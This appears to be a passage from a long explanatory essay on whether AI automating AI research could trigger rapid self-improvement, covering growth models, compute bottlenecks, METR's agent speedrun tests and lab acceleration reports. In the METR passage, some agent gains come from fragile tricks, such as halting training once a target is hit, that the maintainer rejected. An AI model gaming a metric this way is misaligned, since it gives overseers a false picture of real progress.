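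The model's input is the cost of running an AI, and only the estimate from prices measures that. Tadepalli added the other estimates because this one comes from a small set of open AI models over about a year and a half. If we leave out the very low estimate and keep the relative weights of the rest, efficiency returns rise from 1.07 to 1.26. The tenfold yearly gain that Ho considers most likely would give 2.7, though that gain is in training and probably comes in large part from better data. The central value is close to 1 partly because of how Tadepalli weighted the sources.

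### Checking the capability estimate

Capability returns look comfortably high, but the Pareto exponent of 1.31 was estimated from the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so the data provide little evidence about projects that take weeks. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work.

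Capability returns would still be about 1.4 in that case. They would also be about 1.4 with the original exponent if σ were 0, meaning that work on one task couldn't make up for a shortage on another. With both changes, they would be 0.54, and capability would be the bottleneck.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that tasks of 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AIs than tasks of two minutes, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

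GPT-4, one of the best AIs of 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, so some of the fast growth since then came from crossing the easy range. The slower trend from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, would still give capability returns of 2.3, but that period also includes the easy range. METR's published chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and 29 per cent of the chart's task lengths are experts' estimates instead of measured times.

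A more serious problem is the assumption of a sharp boundary between tasks an AI can do and tasks it can't. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from ordinary jobs. The output was usable without edits 60 per cent of the time. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long.

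Because the slope is so gentle, a small improvement in the success rate produces a large increase in the time horizon. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AIs could complete at a given success rate doubled in 2.7 months. But over those months, the success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only about two percentage points. Failure rates took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. If each doubling of the time horizon had automated 60 per cent of the remaining work, a single doubling would have cut the failure rate from 40 per cent to 16 per cent.

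If we put that slower rate into Tadepalli's formula, treating the failure rate as the human-only share and keeping the other inputs, capability returns come out at about 0.4. This substitution is crude because the tasks came from all kinds of jobs and few resemble AI research. METR's software tasks are closer to AI research, and success on them falls much more steeply with length. But research also includes judging ideas and writing up results, and if those tasks are more like ordinary office work in this respect, the baseline of 3.45 is far too high.

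### Quality within a task

Tadepalli's model drops the implausible assumption that students can be traded for Radford across research as a whole, but keeps it within each task. It treats an AI that does a task brilliantly as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. This is reasonable for fixing routine bugs, where ten adequate programmers can fix about as many as one excellent programmer. It is much less reasonable for choosing a research direction, because a hundred mediocre proposals may not include a good one.

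The required quality also affects how much work counts as automated. In the study of ordinary jobs, AIs' work was at least minimally acceptable 60 per cent of the time, but better than an average employee's only 27 per cent of the time. If AIs could do those shares of research tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about tenfold by the lower standard and only 2.2-fold by the higher one.

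The model defines capability as the share of human tasks that AIs can do, so it can't measure how far an AI surpasses people. An AI that chose experiments better than any human would appear in the model only as a more efficient worker on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasts emphasise. The model also never reaches full automation, and it omits the computing power that experiments need. It therefore covers only the part of Naam's question about how quickly AIs come to do work that people can already do.

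### How much a better researcher is worth

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to estimate what better algorithms would provide once AIs had fully automated AI research. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold gain in effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI, each 1.25 times as fast and also more able. The gain in ability would be about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals, or roughly a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best.

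Greenblatt calls the estimate speculative. It relies partly on exams designed for people. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on them. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggested a much larger effect, between two and six standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

An AI company could in principle use the whole gain to make its AIs smarter. Redwood Research expects it to add copies as well, because some work benefits more from extra workers than from better ones. Rapid progress would also require shorter training runs, which favour smaller and faster AIs.

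Greenblatt's split gives 3.75 times as much AI labour for a tenfold gain, counting only the number and speed of researchers. Under the standard model, the same gain would be equivalent to ten times as much labour. To make up the difference, an improvement of 1.2 standard deviations would have to make each researcher about 2.7 times as productive.

We can compare this with differences between people. Greenblatt suggests that the few best researchers at an AI company might be three standard deviations above its median employee. If productivity rises by a constant factor with each standard deviation, the standard model's conversion implies that the best are about 12 times as productive as the median. Greenblatt believes the gap in AI research is large but gives no measurement.

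Cunningham and colleagues make the same conversion using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They use studies of how developers can trade training computation for running computation to estimate how many extra copies of an AI would match a gain in its ability. Their figures imply that each doubling of training efficiency improves AIs by an amount equivalent to between one and two doublings in their number. The upper end agrees with Forethought's decision to double r to account for gains in ability. But the calculation combines studies of different tasks and different generations of AI, and it again assumes that enough copies can match a better AI.

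The same paper also includes a calculation that avoids this assumption by using the rise in research productivity per point on the index. If research on efficiency has returns of 1, acceleration requires productivity to rise by about 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, productivity would have risen by only about 9 per cent a point.

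The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But the return on the most recent of the 16 points could be higher than the average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In a research note, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and identifies the effect of better AIs on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the model.

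## Computing power, data and controlled experiments

Even the best researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month and one in 20 works, so it finds five improvements. If AIs produced a hundred times as many ideas of the same quality, it would still find five. Researchers with better judgement would choose more promising ideas, but even if every experiment succeeded, the laboratory would find only 100 improvements a month, 20 times as many as before. To progress faster than that with the same chips, it would need experiments that use less computing power, or larger improvements.

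Judgement helps more with some problems than with others. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that if the quality of each idea is unrelated to the quality of any other, a brilliant researcher does no better than one who tests ideas at random. But if similar ideas give similar results, every test provides clues about untried ideas. Finding a number between 1 and 10,000 takes about 5,000 guesses on average if the guesser learns only whether each guess is right, but at most 14 if the guesser also learns whether each wrong guess is too high or too low.

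### Replacing chips with researchers

The elasticity of substitution (σ), which Tadepalli applied to research tasks, can also describe the trade-off between researchers and computing power. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose researchers' salaries double while the price of computing stays the same. If σ is 2, the company uses four times as much computing per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.41 times as much, because computing is a poor replacement for researchers.

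The same number determines how much adding researchers helps when the set of chips is fixed. The table shows total research effort as a multiple of its starting level, assuming staff and computing are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
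| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to the staff's share of research spending, which is why Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r to a third. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AIs contribute, so an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

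### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so the companies' responses should show how easily they could substitute computing for staff. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of chips and an estimate of the computing used for research.

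When Whitfill and Wu used computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

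The answers differ because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose salaries double, a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the leading models take 100 times as much computing to train. Computing is now 20 times cheaper relative to salaries, so if companies spend a larger share of their budgets on it, they seem to find it a good replacement for people. But an experiment at the size of the leading models now costs ten times as much, or five times as much relative to salaries. If companies spend a larger share of their budgets on these experiments even though they have become more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

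Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would change the estimate of σ only if the true ratio varied.

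The first estimate has better data but fails a basic check. If computing power itself were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

How much research a company's chips can support depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, and their estimates of σ don't change as long as the small tests stay the same fraction of full size. But if smarter AIs kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests, the same chips would support more and more research.

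### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can miss an innovation that works best in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm that is twice as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 1,000 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If the advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computing, that factor is about 1.9. A company that had adopted this algorithm could then make its training runs 1,000 times larger and measure a further 6.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency without discovering anything new.

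Much of the recorded progress in language models may be of this kind. The equation that Ho and others published in 2024 implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to reproduce that gain with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove an innovation from a model, retrain it and measure how much performance drops. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in small training runs. They estimated from other published work that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

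*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that innovations can also overlap, saving less computing power together than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Two changes that each halve the computing power needed for training might together reduce it to a third instead of a quarter, so multiplying published improvements can exaggerate progress.

To explain the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different designs at a range of sizes. Most innovations helped about equally at every size. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which processes many words at once. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Their paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes less than 10 per cent of the total improvement at the scale of leading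 models in 2025 to innovations that help equally at every size. That figure is extrapolated from smaller runs, so it depends on the trends continuing.

A hundredfold gain over those 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report the same two rates for small and leading models. If research input tripled every year, as they assume, r would be about 0.37 for small models and 0.83 for leading ones. These values leave out improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But both are below the threshold even before any reduction for a shortage of computing power.

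### If computing power stands still

Past efficiency gains may therefore be a poor guide to what AIs could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation, in which the computing power available for training limits how much better algorithms can help. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it further to a million adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

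They also explain why the real limit could be less strict. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their training runs kept growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would help only at a fixed size. AIs with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

A public competition supports this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set level of performance on eight chips as quickly as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they reduced the time from 45 minutes to less than two. Most early records used techniques already developed elsewhere. But from the start of 2025 most contributions were original, and the time still fell by 57 per cent. So people can make training much faster on fixed hardware when that is their goal, though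 gains on such a small model may not carry over to large ones.

### How quickly AI agents run out of improvements

METR (2026) used the same competition to compare people with AI agents, which plan and run their own experiments. It measured the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better on budgets below the horizon and people on budgets above it, where paying a person becomes cheaper.

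METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for other records and estimated that each 1 per cent saved took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave agents built on six different models 32 chips each and up to $10,000 to spend on chips and on running the model. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the time by about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 per cent. By comparison, people had put in work worth about $250,000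 since the competition began.

Some of these savings would be of little use to anyone else. The competition's maintainer judged about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept. The rest came mainly from fragile tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he praised GPT-5.5 for finding a faster way to load the training data.

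The dollar values depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The agents also started from code that already included some improvements by AI, so they had fewer easy ones left to find. The results are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later.

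These agents had plenty of computing power for the task, so a lack of it doesn't explain why they stalled. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, while the two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck "was ideas, not compute". That is more plausible for a model that trains in two minutes than for a leading model, where a single reliable test can cost millions of dollars.

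METR's human data also bear on how quickly ideas get harder to find. As training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, the work needed for each further 1 per cent reduction hardly changed, which would put β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were running out but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. The work needed for each improvement can therefore stay constant even as ideas get harder to find, if the researchers are getting better too.

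### The apple-picking model

A simple model explains why agents might start quickly and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lower ones, though it picks those more cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

apples left = h × e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − h) × e^(−uH)

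Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, H and M are the amounts spent on people and agents, and u and v are the rates at which people and agents find apples per unit of money spent. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose a person picks about 9.5 per cent of the remaining apples for each $1,000, and the agent picks four times as fast per dollar but can reach only 60 per cent of the apples.

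| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 52% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 59% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 60% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon is about $8,700. Someone with a larger budget should switch to people after spending only about $3,800 on agents, because by then another dollar spent on people picks more apples. Once the low apples are gone, a second agent of the same kind adds almost nothing, so agents that can replace one person for a week can't necessarily replace two people for a week or one person for two weeks.

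This matters for forecasts because most growth models treat AI as a lasting increase in the number or speed of researchers. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead brings a burst of improvements, after which people keep making improvements at the same percentage rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty note that frequent releases could make these bursts look like smooth progress.

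Agents can still improve themselves without limit in this model if the tree has enough apples at the right heights. Each batch of apples makes the next generation taller, and progress sustains itself if the newly reachable apples add more height than the previous batch did. In terms of time horizons, each doubling must lead to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. Nobody knows how many easy improvements remain at each height, and the number probably varies by area. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents can reach relatively few improvements in pretraining, because testing is slow and expensive, and more in cheaper areas, such as the prompts and software that direct a model.

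Their other examples also show real but limited gains. In one two-day run, an agent working for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, which shows how loose these estimates are. METR's best result, $3,300, would pay for only 22 hours of such work.

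Speeding up one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better programs, sped up an important component of the code that trains Gemini models by 23 per cent. Whitfill and Wu report that this shortened training by only 1 per cent. Even if the component had taken no time, the saving would have been about 5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce growth spurts, in which progress is fast until the parts AI can't improve make up most of the work.

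### Experiments that could settle more

The agents' results don't show whether the agents were limited by a lack of good ideas or by a lack of computing power for larger tests. Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments, including one in which a company would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. This would show how much progress depends on computing power when the researchers are equally able. The company could also test the same algorithms at many sizes to see whether small runs predict the results of large ones.

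Measuring the effect of data needs a separate experiment, because better algorithms and better data usually arrive together. Researchers could train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, then compare both with the originals. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software-only explosion less likely. Cunningham and colleagues add that better filtering of web text is probably a one-off gain, but practice environments might keep improving.

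Gundlach and colleagues have tested algorithms at several model sizes, but not at the size of the leading models, where few organisations could afford such tests. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to randomise how they allocate staff and computing power. They suggest two cheaper options: varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

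Answers to those three questions would be enough for a rough estimate of σ. Suppose that doubling both inputs would double the pace of progress. If doubling either one alone would make progress 1.33 times as fast, σ is about 0.5, and extra AI researchers would soon run out of useful work. If doubling either one alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, σ is about 2, and extra AI researchers could compensate for a lack of chips. Managers' guesses might not be precise enough to distinguish 1.33 from 1.46, so a real experiment would be much more useful.

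### Feedback through chips and the economy

A shortage of computing power would be less of an obstacle if AI helped to relieve it, by designing better chips or earning the money to buy more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues have a growth model that allows for any number of such feedback loops. They ask how much a 1 per cent increase in each input speeds up the growth of every input. The table gives an invented example with two inputs.

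| Increase | Software improves faster by | Computing power grows faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more efficient software | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1% more computing power | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Both | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Software alone can't sustain acceleration here, because 0.7 is less than 1, and neither can computing power alone. But a 1 per cent increase in both makes both grow 1.1 per cent faster, so together they accelerate. With more inputs, growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

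This is how Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years from full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere. A little automation in other sectors can matter a great deal when software is already near the threshold. Chip research is an especially promising area to automate, since each doubling of it has come with about five doublings of transistors. But the six-year figure comes from a simple simulation with assumed levels of automation, so it isn't a forecast.

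The economic loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But investors still provide most of the money, so spending on computing depends on what they expect AI to earn. AI's effect on the wider economy is harder to see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

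Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A company that wants more computing power needs chips, electricity and buildings, and it may also need its neighbours' consent. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States because of local opposition.

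## Reports from inside AI laboratories

AI companies have detailed records of their own staffing, computing and test results, which outside researchers can only estimate. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on such records at Anthropic, and OpenAI published a measure of how much its models had improved since 2022. Both showed that progress had recently become much faster. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would several other causes, and even a speed-up caused entirely by AI may fade.

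### Twice the pace at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

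The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026, on LessWrong) puts the new trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15.

Each point on this kind of index represents a percentage gain. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues find that models trained with ten times the computing power score about 15 points higher. If AECI works the same way, Anthropic's effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows almost 90-fold a year. "Twice as fast" would then mean two tenfold gains in the time one used to take.

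The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

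Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

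An earlier disagreement shows that the wording of such results can matter a lot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

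### How much AI would have to help

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up. If larger runs and better software used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

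If researchers and computing power for experiments are equally important and only the researchers speed up, they must work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress and nine times as fast to triple it.

Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the AI help that doubled the pace a year ago is no longer enough to keep it doubled. Cotra guesses that keeping that pace now requires researchers to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic staff informally report being about 12 times as productive.

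The match is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that METR's doubling is real and comes from AI, so it can't confirm either. It also assumes that extra research labour can partly make up for a lack of computing power. If computing power is a stricter limit than the calculation assumes, either researchers must have sped up even more or METR's explanation is wrong.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave less direct measurements in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The average Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may ask for code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing. Even if all the extra code is useful, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding and now codes eight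 times as fast gets only 1.8 times as much done overall.

Favaro and Clark also compared the choices that Claude and human researchers made in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is more relevant to the feedback loop than lines of code, because good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning choices were, and a researcher whose choices are usually only slightly better may save very little computing power.

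### Other explanations for the speed-up

OpenAI's models had already gone through a similar change without much help from AI agents. In 2024, the company began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, these reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, after which performance improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

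The blogger nostalgebraist applies this to Anthropic in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on LessWrong. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024. Its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the new trend looks much like OpenAI's after its own speedup. If reasoning models had caused one doubling and AI assistance another, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they aren't. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may have just adopted the new kind of training later.

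METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it gives other causes a larger role in late 2025. They disagree about why progress has stayed fast since then, and METR saw internal evidence on this that nostalgebraist couldn't see. But OpenAI's experience shows that a new training method can double the pace of progress for a long time, so a lasting speed-up doesn't by itself show that AI assistance is the cause.

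One unusually good model could also make a trend look steeper. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's Mythos models brought a substantial jump, followed by a moderate acceleration as staff began to use them. METR argued that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, but dprkay says that a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. The lasting part of the speed-up would then be smaller than METR's central estimate.

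Revenue growth can accelerate across the AI industry even when it doesn't at any single company. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased. If both companies kept growing at the same rates, the combined rate would rise towards Anthropic's and level off.

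### Falling loss at OpenAI

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use the measure to set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

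overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

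The ratio is high partly because the first number is low. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure.

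gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI failed to scale up its first stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, along with computing power that the company hadn't been able to use. If the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 had instead been spread evenly from GPT-4's release to autumn 2026, it would have averaged about 0.04 a year. That is twice the earlier trend instead of seven times. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but it is a good explanation to test, because it implies that the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

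The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for this, the figures would understate its progress in the middle years and exaggerate the later acceleration.

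Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but listed several drawbacks of using loss to set limits, including that it leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning. The next day, METR researchers offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend when broader indices of ability hadn't. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even if the hypothesis is wrong, the mismatch is a good reason not to read a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in AI progress.

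The largest gap in the evidence is data on inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found little public data on how much computation companies have used to train models since 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. OpenAI did say in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

That growth implies a lower r, because the work of AIs counts as research input. If people and experiments had been growing threefold a year, or 1.7-fold in six months, and AI coders made up 5 per cent of research spending, a 100-fold increase in the coders' work would raise the growth in total research input from 1.7-fold to 2.1-fold. If efficiency still rose by only 1.7-fold, r would be about 0.73 instead of 1. OpenAI hasn't published the actual percentage, so we don't know how large the correction should be.

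### One-off boosts and feedback

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, r could still be below 1. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and AI then doubles the pace, so efficiency grows ninefold a year. The table shows the growth rates that Jones's equation predicts from there in four cases, with λ at 0.6. Each rate is given relative to the old rate.

| What happens after the pace doubles | r | At first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
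|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help stays the same and hiring continues as before | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AIs do all the research with a fixed number of chips | 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| AIs do all the research and the number of chips triples every year | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| AIs do all the research with a fixed number of chips | 1.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In the first row, AI makes every researcher about 3.2 times as productive and then stops improving as an assistant. The pace doubles immediately, but the easy ideas also run out sooner, and most of the extra speed disappears within a year. As Cotra points out, maintaining the new pace requires more and more help. Under this equation, a company whose workforce used to double every year would need its combined human and AI workforce to quadruple every year.

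In the second row, better AIs increase the research workforce, but the work gets harder more quickly than the workforce grows. After three years, progress is back to its old pace and still slowing.

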